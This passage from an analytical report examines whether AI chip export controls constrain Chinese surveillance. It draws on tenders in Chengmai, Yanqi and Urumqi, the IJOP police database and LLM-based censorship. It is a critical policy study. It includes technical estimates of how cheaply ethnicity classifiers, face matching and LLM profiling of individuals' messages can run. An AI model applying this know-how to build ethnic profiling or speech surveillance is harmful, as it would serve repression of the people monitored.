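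Software may further reduce the computing needed. *A Simple Baseline for Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) reports that a standard Qwen model given only the last four frames scored 67.7 per cent on a common test, compared with 59.2 per cent for the best system specialised for remembering long videos. The Qwen model's memory use stayed low and did not grow with the length of the video.

Another approach is to use the language model only once, as in *SurgStreamer* (2026), a system for watching surgical operations. The model translates a written request into instructions for a small monitor, which then does all the watching. The monitor used 0.64 gigabytes of memory and took about 10 milliseconds to process each second of video. A streaming video-language model used about 9 gigabytes and took 0.34 to 0.74 seconds, and it had to repeat that work for every additional request. The monitor was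 also more accurate than a general video model used without further training, which raised a false alert in every stretch of video where the object was absent. But an operating theatre has a short list of tools and a predictable order of events, so a monitor for a street would probably be larger and give more false alarms.

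## The hardware specified in Chinese surveillance projects

Chinese public bodies buy much of their surveillance equipment by tender. A police bureau publishes a description of what it wants, companies bid, and the bureau signs a contract with the winner. The paperwork often lists the equipment down to the model of graphics card, so researchers can compare estimates of computing needs with what buyers asked for.

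In the best-documented cases, every AI chip that a buyer or builder named falls outside today's export-control thresholds, including those in a Xinjiang computing centre that once ranked among the world's 150 fastest. The ratings below are calculated from the manufacturers' published speeds.

| Site and task | Date | AI chip | TPP per chip | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Megvii, test of face recognition with ethnicity alerts | January 2018 | Nvidia P4 | 176 | not stated |
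| Urumqi, police video analysis, first machine | 2018 | Nvidia P100 | about 300 | 1,000 video feeds at once |
| Urumqi, second machine | 2019 | Nvidia V100 | about 2,000 | not stated |
| Chengmai County, street cameras | December 2022 | Nvidia T4, at least eight | 1,040 | 210 cameras |
| Yanqi school, access control | October 2024 | Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti or AMD RX 7600 XT | about 1,400 or 720 | 15 face terminals |

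Only the V100 exceeds a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600, the lowest threshold in the rules, but entry 3A090 does not cover it.

### Chengmai County, 2022

In December 2022, two months after the first chip controls, the government of Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, awarded a $6 million contract for a camera network. IPVM, a Pennsylvania research group that covers the surveillance industry, obtained the 85-page document. According to Candid.Technology's *Nvidia and Hikvision under fire for Uyghur surveillance in China*, the contractor had three months to install 210 cameras, along with drones, routers and camera poles. The cameras came from Hikvision, the largest Chinese maker of surveillance equipment. The equipment list included a server with at least eight Nvidia T4 cards.

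Hikvision's software for the Chengmai project analyzes faces, bodies and video, and sorts people as Uyghur, non-minority or unknown. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim Turkic people from Xinjiang, about 1,800 miles away in north-west China. The government has detained a million or more of them there since 2016.

The server has eight T4 cards for 210 cameras, or about 26 cameras per card. One card can handle face recognition for about 38, so the server has some spare capacity. Face templates for all of Chengmai's roughly half a million residents would take up 256 megabytes, a sixtieth of one card's memory.

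The eight T4s have a combined TPP of 8 × 1,040 = 8,320, which is 53 per cent of one H200's and 1.7 times an A100's. On paper, a single H200 could therefore replace the whole server, but an exporter would need a licence to send the H200. Licence requirements based on ratings do not apply to the T4s, because each card is rated separately.

The controls would hardly have raised the project's cost either. T4s sold for two or three thousand dollars each, so eight came to less than half a per cent of the contract's value. Paying a smuggler five times that price would have added about two per cent to the county's bill.

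Adding ethnicity detection to face recognition takes almost no extra computing. The software already performs billions of multiply-accumulates to make a face template, which consists of 512 numbers. A developer can build a classifier for three ethnic groups by multiplying those numbers by one set of parameters per group, which takes 1,536 more multiply-accumulates. Training the classifier requires photographs labelled by ethnicity, which the Chinese authorities can supply.

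The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* quotes the contract as calling Uyghur detection part of the product's "Standard Configuration". Five months earlier, Hikvision had said that its cameras no longer came with software that identifies minorities. Biometric Update's *More reports that Hikvision, Nvidia still involved in China ethnic surveillance* reports that the company said it removed the software in 2018. Either the claim was false or the county paid for a function that the product's current version lacked.

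The legal barrier in this case was the Entity List, which has included Hikvision since October 2019. Nvidia said it had sold Hikvision nothing since that year and knew of no customer supplying the project. According to a correction to the China Project's article, the county did not award the contract directly to Hikvision. Another firm could therefore have bought the cameras from Hikvision and the cards from a dealer.

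### Tests and tenders for ethnicity alerts

A similar project preceded Chengmai. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) describes a confidential test report, dated 8 January 2018, that researchers found on Huawei's European website. Huawei supplied the servers, storage, cameras and cloud platform, and Megvii, one of the largest Chinese face-recognition companies, supplied the software. Engineers tested dozens of basic functions, including a "Uyghur alert", which passed. According to Biometric Update's *Huawei accused of using ethnicity-based biometrics to develop alert for Chinese authorities*, the system could play back the ten seconds of video before and after it identified a Uyghur.

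The test ran on Nvidia's Tesla P4, an inference card from 2016 with a TPP of 176. The combined TPP of nine P4s would be just below the lowest threshold in the rules. The card was powerful enough for commercial use at the time, since Nvidia had advertised in 2017 that P4s made Huawei's video product 22 times faster.

Huawei told IPVM that this was only a test and nobody had deployed the system. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face-recognition package that the two companies had tested together, though it's unclear whether this was the same software. The document is good evidence of what a P4 could do in January 2018, but weak evidence that any police force used this system.

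The tenders are better evidence of police demand. IPVM found 12 government projects, dated between January 2018 and October 2019, that required software that detects Uyghurs. None is in Xinjiang. The buyers included the provincial police of Gansu, the police of Beijing's Chaoyang district, a paramilitary police unit in Qingdao and a court in Guangxi. IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* also counts at least eight police projects that required Nvidia and Intel chips for detecting Uyghurs. The two sets probably overlap.

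The 12 tenders date from 2018 and 2019, so even without the model numbers, we know that bidders could not have offered an Nvidia chip that today's rules would control. Nvidia's best data-centre chip in those years was the V100, which today's thresholds don't cover, and its best gaming and workstation cards had about the same rating. Most of the projects were also fairly small. Yongtai County in Fujian, for example, wanted 350 high-definition channels, which about ten T4s could handle.

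These buyers accepted a lot of error. A 2017 draft government guideline asked for only 70 per cent accuracy in detecting Uyghurs. If one passer-by in 1,000 were Uyghur and the software were right 70 per cent of the time for everybody, it would wrongly flag about 300 of every 1,000 passers-by, and only about one alert in 430 would be correct. Police who specify a system like that either don't expect to act on each alert or don't mind stopping the wrong people, and in either case a lack of computing isn't holding them back.

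As far as the documents show, some police in Xinjiang bought surveillance systems without AI chips. In a New York Times investigation reprinted in Low (2020), *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology*, Paul Mozur and Don Clark found that the police of Yanqi and Qitai counties bought systems in 2019 that ran on lower-end Intel processors. In April 2020 the police of Kizilsu prefecture bought a computing platform that ran on similar Intel servers, although the US had blacklisted that bureau the year before.

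### The Yanqi school, 2024

The most detailed equipment list is for a "smart campus" that Yanqi Vocational Technical School ordered in October 2024. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi 2026), a study for the Washington research organisation C4ADS, describes the project. The school belongs to the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation under American sanctions that runs cities, farms and companies in the region. Researchers and UN officials have criticised vocational schools in Xinjiang as places of forced assimilation.

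The contract was worth 796,900 yuan (about $113,000) and was due for completion by March 2025. It included 15 Hikvision face-recognition terminals, five for the canteen and ten for building entrances. Each terminal can store 50,000 faces, identifies a person in under 0.2 seconds and checks that nobody is holding up a photograph. When a student breaks curfew or enters the wrong building, the system sends an alert with the student's picture and details.

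A terminal can do all this on a very small chip. At 512 bytes each, 50,000 templates take up 26 megabytes. At full speed, a chip rated at one trillion 8-bit operations per second, with a TPP of 8, needs about 25 milliseconds to make a template of a face with ResNet-100 and about a twentieth of a millisecond to compare it with all 50,000. Even at a fifth of that speed, the whole job takes less than the 0.2 seconds the school asked for.

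The contract also covered ten desktop computers, each with an RTX 4060 Ti (or AMD's RX 7600 XT as an alternative), and a video-editing machine with an RTX 3050. These are gaming cards, so the 4,800 threshold applies to them, and the most powerful of the three has a TPP of about 1,400.

Kondi writes that the desktop cards handle the face recognition. That may be right, but the equipment list doesn't prove it. The terminals already recognise faces, and many offices would buy a desktop with a mid-range gaming card to display camera feeds and print attendance reports. A supplier could have chosen the AMD card and an AMD processor for the desktops, but the school named Nvidia and Intel parts without an alternative for the video-editing machine.

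C4ADS (2026) concludes in its summary that the chips fall below the threshold, which exposes "a critical gap" in the controls. The thresholds do miss these chips, but a rule strict enough to stop this purchase based on the chips' performance rating would also have to cover ordinary gaming computers, and the face terminals would still have worked without the desktops' graphics cards. C4ADS recommends other tools, including Entity List additions and checks after shipment.

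### The Urumqi Cloud Computing Center

The computing centre in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital, is probably the known surveillance site most likely to have needed frontier chips. It opened in 2016 using Intel and Nvidia chips, with backing from Sugon, a Chinese maker of servers and supercomputers that also supplies the army and security forces. The security forces run two data centres next door, and six prisons and re-education centres are nearby. In August 2017, local officials said the centre would support Sharp Eyes, a police video programme, and could search 100 million photos in a second. By 2018, according to company disclosures that Mozur and Clark cite, its computers could connect to 10,000 video feeds and analyse 1,000 of them at once.

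TOP500's *Xinjiang SC Center*, an entry in the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists two machines. The first used P100 chips and entered the ranking in November 2018 at number 221, with a peak speed of 2.4 petaflops. The second used V100s and ranked number 135 a year later, with a peak of 3.9 petaflops.

Neither chip's rating would trigger a licence requirement today. The P100 is far below every threshold, and the V100 is in the gap described above. The 2022 rule, which also tested connection speed, would not have covered the V100 either.

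The supercomputer rule would not have applied either. It starts at 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing, the kind TOP500 measures. The faster of the two machines had about a 25th of that, and together they peaked at 6.3 petaflops, about a 16th of the limit. Both appear in the TOP500 rankings from November 2019 to November 2020.

The TOP500 figures also make it possible to work out how many AI chips the centre had. The ranking counts processor cores and the GPU's main computing blocks together as "cores", and a V100 has 80 such blocks. The second machine's 44,720 cores fit a standard layout of 130 servers, each with two 12-core Intel processors and four V100s:

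130 × (2 × 12 + 4 × 80) = 44,720

The peak speed also fits this layout, so the machine almost certainly had 520 V100s. The same method gives 480 P100s in 120 servers for the first machine. In total TPP, the 480 P100s equal about nine H200s or 140 T4s, and the 520 V100s equal about 60 H200s. One or two racks of current chips would match a computer that caused alarm in 2019.

The centre could analyse only 1,000 of its 10,000 connected feeds. If computing power set that limit, then chips were scarce in 2018 at the heart of the country's most intensive police surveillance, and withholding them would have left nine out of ten cameras unanalysed. This is the best public evidence for the argument CNAS made in 2022. A shortage of computing power would also explain why the centre bought V100s, which gave it about seven times the rating of the first machine.

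There are reasons to doubt that reading. If the P100 machine did the video work, it handled about two feeds per card. By the face-recognition estimates, 1,000 feeds need only about 26 T4s, a fifth of the first machine's total rating. The centre's software may have been wasteful, or tracked cars and behaviour as well as faces. The computer may have spent most of its time on other work. Sugon told the New York Times that the centre's systems for reading number plates and similar tasks had proved ineffective and that it had switched them to other uses. But state media were still describing the site as a centre for processing video and images in September 2020, so it is hard to fully accept that the computer was mostly doing other work.

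Even if police still need as much computing per feed as the centre had in 2018, analysing all 10,000 feeds would take about 1,400 T4s. That is a large order, but a regional government could afford it, and every card would be below the export-control threshold. The photo search needs less hardware, since 100 million templates of 512 bytes each fit in the memory of four T4s.

The case does show a weakness in fixed thresholds. The authorities in Urumqi bought V100s for the centre when these were frontier chips. If the US had set a threshold in 2019 just below the best chip on the market, as it did in 2022, the V100s would have been restricted. The threshold BIS set in 2022 leaves that whole generation of chips unrestricted.

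In June 2019 the Trump administration restricted the supplier, Sugon, by putting it on the Entity List. The chips in the centre had been sold before then. The centre added no further machines to the TOP500 list, and its ranking fell at every update, to 467 in November 2023. Perhaps Sugon could no longer get the chips, but the decline doesn't prove that the centre stopped growing. Chinese institutions in general submitted few new machines in those years, and a police computer doesn't need to appear in an international ranking.

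### How C4ADS chose its cases

Kondi picked out the projects that mentioned data centres from about 420,000 that the regional government and the Production and Construction Corps had approved in Xinjiang. The study maps the companies that build and run these centres and examines two cases closely. Kondi chose the Yanqi school for its ties to the Corps, and the Xinjiang subsidiary of the state-owned operator China Telecom for its size, how often it appears in government documents and its links to the defence industry.

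The study describes its cases as "specific examples rather than comprehensive trends" and warns against extrapolating from them. It gives no count of the projects that mention data centres or of those that name a chip, so readers can't calculate what share of Xinjiang's systems runs on sub-threshold hardware. It may also have missed some projects, because a police order for cameras and a recognition server might never use the search term "data centre".

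Within those limits, the wider finding matches the Yanqi case. In the documents from 2024 and 2025, Intel processors appear across the data-centre projects, and some buyers required compatibility with Nvidia and AMD products. Kondi reports that all the technology identified in those documents was below the level of the banned chips. The study contrasts this with Bloomberg's finding that companies planned to install more than 115,000 controlled Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai.

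Some of the same buyers insisted on Chinese products such as the Kylin operating system. Kondi offers several explanations for this mix, including the need for new systems to work with old equipment and an expectation that banned chips will remain available through smugglers. The need to work with old equipment seems enough to explain the sub-threshold hardware.

A second, broader C4ADS study, published in October 2026, used 346,298 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, according to Tatlow and Feng (2026) in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*. As Introvigne (2026) explains in *The Paper Trail of Repression*, the researchers searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged records that contained at least two, because a single term could come from a tender for school computers or traffic lights. They flagged 368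 contracts in Xinjiang, and public security bureaus were the buyers in 55.

That is roughly one record in 300, in a region with some of the heaviest surveillance in the world. The share is low partly because of the strict filter and the dates covered. The Xinjiang records run from September 2020 to April 2025, but the region built much of its camera network between 2016 and 2019.

### What procurement records cannot show

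A search of public records finds only what the authorities publish. C4ADS acknowledges that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on government websites, and IPVM notes that tender documents stay online for a limited time. Public records are probably least complete where controlled chips are most likely to be found, in the Ministry of State Security (the secret police) and in the most ambitious systems.

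A specification doesn't prove delivery either. IPVM's *Hikvision Wins Project Requiring Ramadan Alerts Against Minorities* (2023) reports on a state university that wanted its "smart campus" to raise an alert when students appeared to be fasting. Hikvision won the project, but its British and Irish office said it never supplied that feature. Kondi found no public source that confirms the status of the Yanqi system. The signed contract in Chengmai is stronger evidence than a tender because it shows what the county agreed to buy, but it doesn't establish that the server is running.

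Installed systems may also work badly. ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society, analysed some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and judged coordination between the cameras to be "partial at best". Purchase records therefore tend to overstate what police can do, while missing records lead to underestimates, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

Many documents describe a system's function without naming its chip. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a face-recognition server that Minzu University, a Beijing university for ethnic minorities, bought for its classrooms, but does not name the processor. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found from procurement records that Nvidia and Intel chips remained "critical" for Chinese policing.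 The finding does not include model numbers, so the chips could be T4s as easily as A100s.

Other contracts are for services. For example, China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary has a four-year contract to house and maintain the servers of a statistics bureau of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps. If a police bureau rents computing in the same way, the contract states a service and a price, and someone else owns the chips.

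The absence of controlled chips from the surveillance records is still informative, because other Chinese public bodies do name them. The C4ADS study of restricted chips found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. One award, to a state institute under the industry ministry, listed four A100s for a "communications management platform". Since public buyers were evidently willing to name a banned chip in a public document three years after the ban, a few police bureaus would probably have done the same if they commonly wanted A100s for their cameras. This inference is only moderately strong, because police have more reason for discretion than universities, and resellers often bury the chips in large mixed orders.

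Police records also contain no information about the hardware that vendors use to train their models, because private companies don't publish tenders. In 2022 Nvidia wrote on its Chinese social media account that two surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, were using its chips to train patrol drones and software that recognises people by their walk. Nvidia told Kang that those relationships have since ended. If the controls slowed companies like these, police contracts would still list the same cameras and small cards as before.

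## Police databases and rule-based risk lists

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police system that picked out many of the people sent to Xinjiang's detention camps, was mostly a very large database. It combines records about residents and sends officers the names of people who meet certain conditions. Ordinary servers can do this, so the IJOP is the clearest case of mass repression that barely depended on AI chips. Face recognition also fed the database, but it is harder to tell how much that added.

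### How records become a list of suspects

Since July 2016, petrol stations in Xinjiang have read each car's number plate and made the driver swipe an identity card, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a study of the IJOP. Each visit adds a row to a table with the plate, the driver's identity number and the time. The vehicle register is another table, which gives the owner's identity number for each plate. To find people driving somebody else's car, the database software looks up the plate in the register and puts the driver on a list if the two identity numbers differ.

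This simplest form of data fusion works whenever two tables share a key, such as a license plate or identity number. China has made that easy by giving every citizen one identity number and requiring it for many public and private services. Without a shared key, software has to estimate from names, addresses or photographs whether two records belong to the same person, and AI models help with that.

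The lookups take very little computing. The software keeps the register sorted, so each comparison halves the number of entries left to search. Finding one plate among ten million takes about 23 comparisons. A million petrol sales a day would need about 23 million comparisons, which one processor core finishes in well under a second.

The volume of data is a bigger problem. Xinjiang has about 25 million residents. If each left 100 records a day, at 200 bytes per record, the system would receive about 29,000 records a second and 500 gigabytes a day. Handling that takes a room of servers and good database software, but a year of records would fit on ten 20-terabyte disks, before backups. Checking every resident against 36 conditions would take 900 million simple tests, which one core could run in a few seconds once the data are in memory. Very little of this work involves multiply-accumulates,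 so an AI chip would be little help. The servers need plenty of memory and fast disks.

### Inside the police app

Officials in Xinjiang use a mobile app to communicate with the IJOP. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they saw the code and many of the screens but none of the data. They found that officials use the app mainly to enter personal information, report anything suspicious, and receive "investigative missions" from the central system.

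The central system collects data from checkpoints, surveillance cameras (some with face recognition), visitor systems at schools and housing compounds, and "wifi sniffers" that log the unique addresses of phones and computers. It also appears to use data from parcel deliveries and electricity meters. Officials add details from home visits, including a person's height, blood type and the colour of their car.

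A mission is an instruction to investigate someone, and it ends with a form for the officer to fill in. The table gives five examples from the app. The entries in the middle column are inferences from the flags, because the app doesn't always show where the system got its information.

| What raises the flag | Records needed | What the officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the owner buys petrol for a car | petrol station scans, vehicle register | picks a reason, such as a loan or a sale, and decides whether it is suspicious |
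| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | meter readings | picks a reason, such as renovation or new appliances |
| The system loses track of a phone | phone location records | finds out why |
| Someone stays abroad "too long" | border records | questions the traveller or the family about the trip and foreign contacts |
| A relative opens a new phone account | family and phone records | asks why the relative wanted a new number |

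The app also lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who went on the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", stopped using a smartphone, or seldom use their front door. A second list covers 51 network tools it treats as suspicious, among them WhatsApp, Skype and many virtual private networks.

From these screens, Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system seems to work on simple conditional statements of the form "if a, then b". The central system remained "largely a black box" to the researchers, and it may also have run statistical models. In 2017 China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the state-owned military contractor behind the IJOP, opened a laboratory in Urumqi to study how to predict security risks from such data. But rules about petrol or electricity don't need a statistical model, and they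 were enough to prompt an officer to visit someone's home.

Lists also control movement. At checkpoints the system picks people out by identity card, phone or face, and the app's code contains three responses: collect information, hold for interrogation, or arrest immediately. Alim, a former detainee who spoke to Human Rights Watch under a false name, moved around freely for a week after his release. Then, as he entered a shopping centre, he set off an alarm triggered simply by matching his identity number to a list. Police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should stay away from public places.

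### The reasons on the Aksu list

The app shows what the IJOP could flag, and a leaked spreadsheet lists people whom officials then detained. Radio Free Asia, a news service funded by the US government, obtained the spreadsheet from an anonymous source in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses its entries for more than 2,000 people from part of Aksu prefecture, whom officials sent to "political education" camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. Each entry gives the date and reason for detention and the batch in which the IJOP flagged the person.

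Most people were on the list because they had a relationship, communicated, or travelled with someone the authorities distrusted. Officials detained a woman, whom the group calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry recorded four calls from a foreign number in March 2017 and the length of each in seconds. When the researchers dialled the number, her sister answered. Searching call records for foreign country codes would have been enough to find Ms. T.

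Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, and they accused none of these people of violence. About one in five had downloaded or shared banned material, and the rest were relatives of someone who had, or of someone already detained on such grounds.

Some reasons can't have come from sensors. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. Somebody must have remembered this or found it in a paper file.

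There is good evidence that the list is genuine, though it covers only one area. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives. Of the 27 Chinese phone numbers in the file, 14 led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which appeared to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. Two experts on the region also judged the list authentic.

An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch how the lists worked in practice. At first the police arrested people for things like spreading terrorist videos. Later every locality got a quota, and officers began to arrest people "randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. To get through a growing backlog of missions, officials asked leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and entered whatever answer closed the case.

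### Leaks from the companies that built it

Those two studies contain little about the systems behind the app. Kang's Associated Press investigation of September 2025 covers part of this gap. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) lists the main sources: more than 20,000 internal emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company; thousands of pages of classified blueprints and ledgers from a military contractor; over 4,000 procurement bids; and interviews with more than 100 people. The leaks came through intermediaries, but three outside experts judged the classified documents authentic.

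The blueprints concern the Golden Shield, a national programme to computerise police records that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes the system a local police bureau got from the programme, which connects a database of residents to similar databases around the country and to a list of people for "high-priority monitoring". Scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and ticket offices check identity cards against the databases and the list. If a listed petitioner (someone who takes a complaint to higher authorities) books a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

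Kang follows a farming family in Jiangsu province, the Yangs, who have been petitioning against the seizure of their land. They tried to go to Beijing about 20 times over a few years, and masked men often grabbed them before they had left. According to a prosecution document, stopping them cost about $37,000.

According to the blueprints, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor, Huadi, on the second phase of the Golden Shield in 2009. Riots broke out in Urumqi that year, and three engineers who then worked for the Xinjiang government told Kang that officials blamed the police for missing the warning signs. The region's databases were not connected, so the government set out to link records from banks, railways and phone companies.

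Landasoft had resold i2, IBM's software for tracing connections between people, and leaked emails show that it copied i2 to make its own product. That product powered the IJOP, which tagged residents with labels such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Officials then questioned people, worked out a risk score and decided whom to detain. The scores often started at 100 points, with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. If each deduction were ten points, calculating the score of a bearded Uyghur man of 30 would take three subtractions and give 70.

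In one week of 2017 the IJOP flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them ended up in detention.

IBM told the AP it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's public security bureau. The Xinjiang government said it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

American products were very important to this system, but AI chips were a small part of it. Its builders preferred Chinese hardware, but engineers told Kang they couldn't replace the foreign software because it performed better and worked with the existing systems. They named database and server software from Oracle and Microsoft, and cloud software from VMware. Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* also lists storage devices from Dell, hard drives that Seagate and Western Digital made for surveillance video, and mapping software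 from IBM, Oracle and Esri. American sales slowed sharply from 2019, but the police already had these products by then.

Even sophisticated mapping functions can take little computing power. Chinese police use "digital fencing", which alerts them when a person on a list leaves a county or province. To test whether a phone is inside a boundary, the software compares the phone's position with each segment of the border, which takes about 10,000 operations for a border of 1,000 segments. Doing this once a minute for a million people would take about 170 million operations a second, less than a tenth of what one processor core can do.

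### What the police would lose without AI chips

If Xinjiang's police had had no AI chips at all, a far harsher restriction than the export controls, they would have lost live face recognition on most street cameras. They could still have scanned identity cards, logged phones, read meters and searched call records. Checkpoints could also have kept comparing faces with identity photographs, which an ordinary processor can do.

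Most of the flags would also have been possible without facial recognition. None of the 36 person types requires it, although it would help with a few, such as a mismatch between a person and an identity card. None of the reasons for detention that Human Rights Watch found in the Aksu list is a camera sighting. The officials wrote only a sentence or two per person, so camera data may have contributed to some entries without being mentioned.

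The system relied most heavily on people. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, according to Human Rights Watch. Kang reports that the police recruited nearly 100,000 officers and set up more than 7,000 outposts, often a few hundred metres apart. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the whole country relies on people in this way. In an interview with Cheung (2024) about his book *The Sentinel State*, he calls China's approach "preventive repression", in which the state acts before anything happens, and says it depends more on a large network of human watchers than on face recognition and satellite tracking.

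Arrest quotas weaken the premise further. Where a quota fixes the number of arrests, better data can change who is sent to a camp but not how many people are. Still, Nureli Abliz, one of the three engineers, said officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and often obeyed the lists without question. A list from a simple database has the same authority as one from an AI model, and perhaps the police would have filled their quotas without either.

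### What automated recognition adds

The best counterargument is that facial recognition collects information that no human staff could. If one officer can watch ten screens, a city with 10,000 cameras needs 1,000 officers at any moment, or more than 4,000 on 40-hour weeks. Even then, the officers could not recognize strangers from a list of 50,000 names. By the earlier estimate, about 260 Nvidia T4 cards could do this for the whole city. Cameras also detect people who leave their phones at home, and they avoid the problem of tired officials inventing answers to close a case, as happened in Xinjiang.

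This argument is probably stronger outside Xinjiang. Few local governments can afford a police post every few hundred metres, so facial recognition cameras do work they could never have hired staff to do. Cameras may also damage a government's standing less than officials visiting people at home. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports a survey experiment with just over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the regime's legitimacy.

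Two studies have tried to measure the effect of police technology across China. Xu's Golden Shield study used difference-in-differences, comparing changes over time in counties that had completed the system with changes in counties that had not. For the first phase, it compared about 40 prefectures that finished by 2005 with about 280 that finished later. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose more in counties with a completed system, while welfare and other public goods worsened. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents no longer has to win everyone's goodwill through public spending.

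That phase consisted mainly of databases, identity scanners and internet monitoring, and it was complete two years before Nvidia sold its first data-centre chips. The result rests on only two years of spending data after completion. The early finishers were also prefectures that the ministry had commended for their work, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. A second model partly addresses that problem by accounting for each county's previous spending.

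To study the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu counted 4,531 detentions of political prisoners between 2006 and 2017. Arrests rose in the 660 pilot counties and districts after the cameras were installed. The cameras went live between 2008 and 2012, before accurate face recognition was available, though police could have added it before the data end in 2017. The data are also sparse, with an average of fewer than two known detentions per county over 12 years, and include only detentions that human rights groups heard about.

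In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of AI. They matched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and found 28,023 contracts for public security. They compared these with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in a database of world news. Police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. A simple comparison is therefore misleading, because the places with the most police AI also have the most protest.

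To get around this, the economists used the weather, which the police can't influence. Weather that makes unrest more likely led to less unrest in prefectures that had already accumulated more police AI. The economists found no such effect for AI contracts with other public buyers, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the police systems themselves made the difference. Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, which is good evidence that automation replaces some police labour.

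The study counts a contract as AI if a face-recognition company won it, but those companies also sell cameras, databases and platforms. One such police contract, in Heilongjiang province, was to expand an "identity information collection system" that would cover at least 30 million people. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from linked records rather than face recognition. The main analysis also leaves out contracts that provinces signed, which make up almost 40 per cent of the total in Xinjiang. Unrest that never reached the news isn't counted, so a police force that got better at keeping protests quiet would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

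The economists also found that two years after a company's first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. They suggest that access to police data may be one reason, along with the revenue. Photographs are important for training face recognition, which would fit that explanation.

The latest contracts date from 2019, so if police AI did reduce protest in these years, it did so without any Nvidia chip that today's rules would control. The study therefore supports the view that AI makes repression more effective, but not the premise that repression needs controlled chips.

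## Language models for censorship and the monitoring of speech and text

The rules that picked people out in Xinjiang work on structured records, such as number plates and border crossings. Most of what people say to each other has no such structure, so censors and police need a language model to search it by meaning. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read a passage and answer questions about it. These models use far more computing than databases or face recognition, so chip controls are more likely to matter here. But a small model could screen 250 million posts a day on several hundred cards below the export-control threshold. Controlled chips become important when a state wants to use a large model or read what everybody says.

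### What a language model adds to a keyword filter

A keyword filter compares each post with a list of banned words, which takes very little computing power. At about 1,000 bytes per post, 250 million posts come to 250 gigabytes, which one processor core can scan in under an hour. Keyword filters are also easy to evade. Chinese internet users have long written "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen massacre in 1989. Censors can add the phrase to the list, but users then invent another.

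Platforms later added classifiers, models trained on labelled examples to recognise one type of content, such as pornography. Classifiers can handle new wording, but each new category requires new examples. A language model needs only a written instruction, such as "flag posts that mock a leader by comparing him to an emperor", which censors can rewrite when the political line shifts.

A language model can also summarise one person's messages. It processes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or one or two Chinese characters. Someone who sends 50 messages a day, each 20 tokens long, produces 30,000 tokens a month. An officer would need about an hour and a half to read them. A model with eight billion parameters can process them in under a minute on one T4 chip and then list the person's friends, complaints and travel plans.

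### Censorship by the platforms

Private companies do most of this reading. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, China leaves the censorship of domestic posts to the platforms, which accept the job as a condition of operating there. *The party's AI*, a study by Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), concludes that AI now does much of the work.

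Baidu, the search company, sells one such system to other firms. Its models screen uploads and sort them into high-risk and standard queues. Human reviewers then judge satire, coded speech and other borderline cases, and their decisions are used to train the models. Clients can run a version on their own servers. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, sells a system that can check nicknames, group messages and announcements in workplace chat software.

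Companies still hire people to review content. In 100 job advertisements from 2025, Ryan and colleagues found that the most common pay for content reviewers was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen". Some of the work is reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them.

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a 300-gigabyte training dataset, leaked in 2025, with 133,000 pieces of content in 38 categories, along with prompts for classifying and ranking them with a language model. Most of the content seems to concern public opinion. The dataset is good evidence that somebody was building a language model to censor political speech, but it doesn't prove that anyone ran a finished system.

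### Minority languages

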